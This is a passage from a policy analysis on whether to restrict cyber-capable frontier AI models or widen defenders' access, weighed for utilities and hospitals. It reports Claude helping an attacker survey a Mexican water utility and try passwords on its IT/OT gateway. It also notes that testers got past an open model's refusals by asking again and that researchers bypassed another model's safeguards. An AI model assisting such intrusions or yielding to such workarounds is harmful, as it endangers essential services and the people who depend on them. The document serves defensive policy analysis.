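Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued on Broadband Breakfast's June panel that adversaries would have the technology within months whatever the United States did. He estimated that China was three to six months behind. Jay Harmon of BorderHawk expected other groups to develop offshoots of existing models, weaker than the best ones but still "plenty powerful enough to wreak havoc". If they are right, a small network company outside the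 programmes will soon face AI-assisted attacks without the model that larger companies used to prepare.

Two other panellists made narrower objections, and neither called for releasing the models to everyone in the published account of the panel. Vaibhav Garg of Comcast argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone who gets access, because the public has an interest in the outcome. He compared this to the 1990s, when the software industry had to work out a coordinated way to disclose vulnerabilities. Amy Robertson, chief engineer for cyber intelligence at the defence contractor MITRE, thought the government's 30-day window might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but was far too short for defenders to organise a response. She wanted early access to go to organisations that could act on the findings and share what they learned.

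A former intelligence official raised a problem for both sides in an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The sectors most at risk have few people who can direct these models, so a rural hospital might gain little even if it got access on the first day.

### Attacks that needed no restricted model

In one well-documented case, an attacker used AI against an essential service before the first restricted release. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, both commercial products. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help with the utility. *AI in the Breach* describes what Dragos learned from more than 350 of the files, mostly malicious scripts that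 AI had written.

The attacker got into the utility's IT network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the business network to the industrial systems and identified it as an important target, although nobody had told it anything about operational technology. It studied the vendor's documentation and then tried many passwords on the server's login page. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the plant's controls.

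Dragos concluded that AI had not given the attacker any new way to attack industrial equipment. Claude's main tool for the intrusion, a 17,000-line program, combined techniques that were already public. But Claude took hours to build tools that would normally take days or weeks, and it pointed an attacker with no apparent knowledge of operational technology (OT) to the most sensitive part of the network. Dragos recommends more monitoring of OT networks, a service it sells.

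This case partly supports both sides. Withholding Mythos would not have protected the utility's IT network, because weaker models were enough to help an attacker get through it. But the intrusion failed at the last barrier, and a model that can discover unknown flaws might have found a way in without the password. That is speculation, but restriction is meant to delay this kind of attack.

Some attackers don't need to discover a flaw. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been attacking controllers in water systems, energy and government facilities since at least March. The group uses the manufacturer's own configuration software on controllers it can reach.

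US agencies warned in August that unidentified attackers were also using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, and called this an "active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The damage from the recent attacks appeared limited. Hackers changed the water pressure in some US towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). *The Telegraph* reported that a British power plant shut down for four days without affecting the wider electricity supply.

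None of these accounts identifies a restricted model as the attackers' tool. Restriction may be keeping such models from these attackers, or they may not need anything better than what they have.

### How far behind are the open models?

An attacker who can't get Mythos can download an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

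AISI measured the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model whose performance was closest to each open one's. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

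The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

These comparisons stop just before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest advances AISI has seen. AISI warns that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those advances. A later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart suggests open models may take longer to do so. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block these tasks.

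Better supporting software can close some of the remaining gap. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on their ability to attack a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind Mythos. When the firm added software that connected Sonnet 5 to hacking tools and kept it on task, the model rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen had not tested open-weight models with similar software tuned for them. If they improve as much, withholding the strongest model gives defenders less time than AISI's figures imply.

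The best-known official warning is less specific than press coverage suggested. On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (United States, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted this as a forecast that the public would have such capabilities within the year, despite developers' restrictions. The statement doesn't mention restricted models, and the agencies published no evidence for the timing.

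### The Frenos study

In October, the security company Frenos published a study of how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems. It tested six frontier models, two US open-weight models and two foreign ones, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down the 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

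For each plan, Frenos told the model the target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions into a workable order. The researchers then checked whether the plan would have reached its goal in the simulation.

| Models | Attack plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
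| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The difference between the first two rows supports restriction, because an attacker limited to open models would have had a much less reliable planner. But the best foreign open model beat three of the frontier models, so closed, expensive models were not always more skilled.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos did not name the models, so it is unclear whether the top three were restricted. If they were, the study shows what restriction keeps from attackers, but if anyone can buy them, attackers may already have planners that succeed nine times in ten.

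A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 36.2% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would have an 89% chance of getting at least one working plan. The real figure would be lower, because a model that fails on a difficult target may fail every time. The attacker would also have to recognise the working plan without the researchers' simulator.

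The study doesn't show that any model could attack a real plant. The models didn't have to find the target or break into it, and some of their plans skipped necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos used fairly simple supporting software, so better tools might have raised the scores. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform that simulates attacks on OT (CIO Influence).

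### What can an operator repair in four to seven months?

The hypothetical utility can make 60 repairs a month. In four months, its model would find 1,600 flaws and its staff would repair 240. In seven months, the totals would be 2,800 and 420. If staff ranked the flaws correctly, they could repair all those that were both exposed and serious (160 in four months, 280 in seven), as long as no repair had to wait for a shutdown. Such waits are hard to avoid in a power station. A station with one planned outage a year has a 33% chance of having it within a given four-month period, and a 58% chance within a given seven-month period.

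An operator's head start also begins only when it gets access. Mythos Preview went to its first partners in early April. If an open-weight equivalent had followed four to seven months later, it would have arrived between early August and early November. US power companies got access to Anthropic's models in late summer, so they would have had a head start of two or three months at best, and might have had none. They could still have benefited earlier from repairs by suppliers that joined Glasswing before them.

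Much of the most useful work doesn't require a restricted model. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of its 2026 review of OT security, reports that 81% of the company's assessments found poor separation between IT and OT, and only 46% found adequate monitoring of the OT network. The Five Eyes agencies also urge organisations to take basic steps: disconnect what needn't be connected, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse for incidents.

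The times in this table are illustrative, for a medium-sized utility with the money and staff to start at once.

| Repair | Time needed | Finished in four months? | Finished in seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take exposed controllers off the internet | 3 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Require a second login step for remote access | 2 months | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor traffic on the OT network | 6 months | No | Yes |
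| Separate IT from OT at every site | 15 months | No | No |
| Replace unsupported controllers | 3 years | No | No |

The first two repairs would protect the utility against attacks like those in Mexico and the United States, whatever model the attacker used. The last two would still be unfinished when comparable open models arrived. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, suggested in October that stability might not return for about a year and a half, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities*. His advice included blocking outside access to the most sensitive networks.

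A lag of a few months therefore helps an operator that already knows its weak points and has staff ready to fix them. An operator that first has to hire people or wait for a budget will probably have fixed little by the time the lag ends.

### Three ways to widen access

Some companies that restrict their models also want defenders to have more help. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter that called for AI defences infrastructure operators can use and urged developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The signatories made no specific commitments, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*.

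Developers could approve more operators, reach operators through security contractors, or release the models generally with stronger misuse safeguards.

| Route | Who gains most | Who gains least | Risk that grows most |
|---|---|---|---|
| More approved operators | Large utilities, hospital groups and network companies with security teams | Small operators with nobody to run the model | Theft or misuse of a login with reduced safeguards |
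| Security contractors | Small operators that can pay for a service or get it free | Operators that no contractor serves | One breach that exposes many operators |
| General release with stronger safeguards | Organisations that don't qualify for approval, including small software suppliers | Defenders whose legitimate requests look like attacks | Attackers who get around the safeguards |

Approving more operators helps those that can check and rank the model's findings themselves, but each approved organisation is another place from which someone could steal access. If each had a 0.5% chance a year of having a login stolen, there would be one theft a year on average among 200 organisations and ten among 2,000. With 200,000 organisations, a number in the range Anthropic considers necessary, there would be 1,000 thefts a year, and restriction would keep out few determined attackers.

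Contractors can help operators that have no security team. According to Hitachi (2026), Anthropic's infrastructure programme takes this approach, building Claude into the products and services of companies that operators already trust. A contractor can also use what it learns at one utility to help the next.

However, those companies are attractive targets. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that attackers increasingly go after suppliers and engineering firms, and that compromising one can give them leverage over dozens of operators. Suppose 40 utilities each have their own access and a 0.5% annual risk of having a login stolen. On average, there would be one theft every five years. If one contractor with that risk served all 40, there would be one theft every 200 years on average, but it could expose every utility at once. The average number of utilities exposed per year would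 be the same in both cases, but if attackers' interest in contractors raised the contractor's risk to 2%, its average would be four times higher.

General release would reach the most defenders, including a two-person network company that access programmes would miss. It would be safe only with stronger safeguards than Fable 5's original ones, which Amazon researchers bypassed. The safeguards would also have to be more precise, or they would block defenders' legitimate work.

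The case for general release gets stronger as open models improve. While the restricted model is far ahead, releasing it could give attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere. Once attackers can download an equivalent model with no effective safeguards, restricting access mainly affects defenders. To know when that point is near, developers and governments would need regular measurements like AISI's, with tests that include the supporting software attackers use.

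Until then, the best route depends on the operator. A large utility with its own engineers has good reason to seek approval, while a rural hospital would probably get more from a contractor that repairs what it finds. The hospital should ask how the contractor protects its clients' results, and who will do the repairs if the contract covers only the scan.
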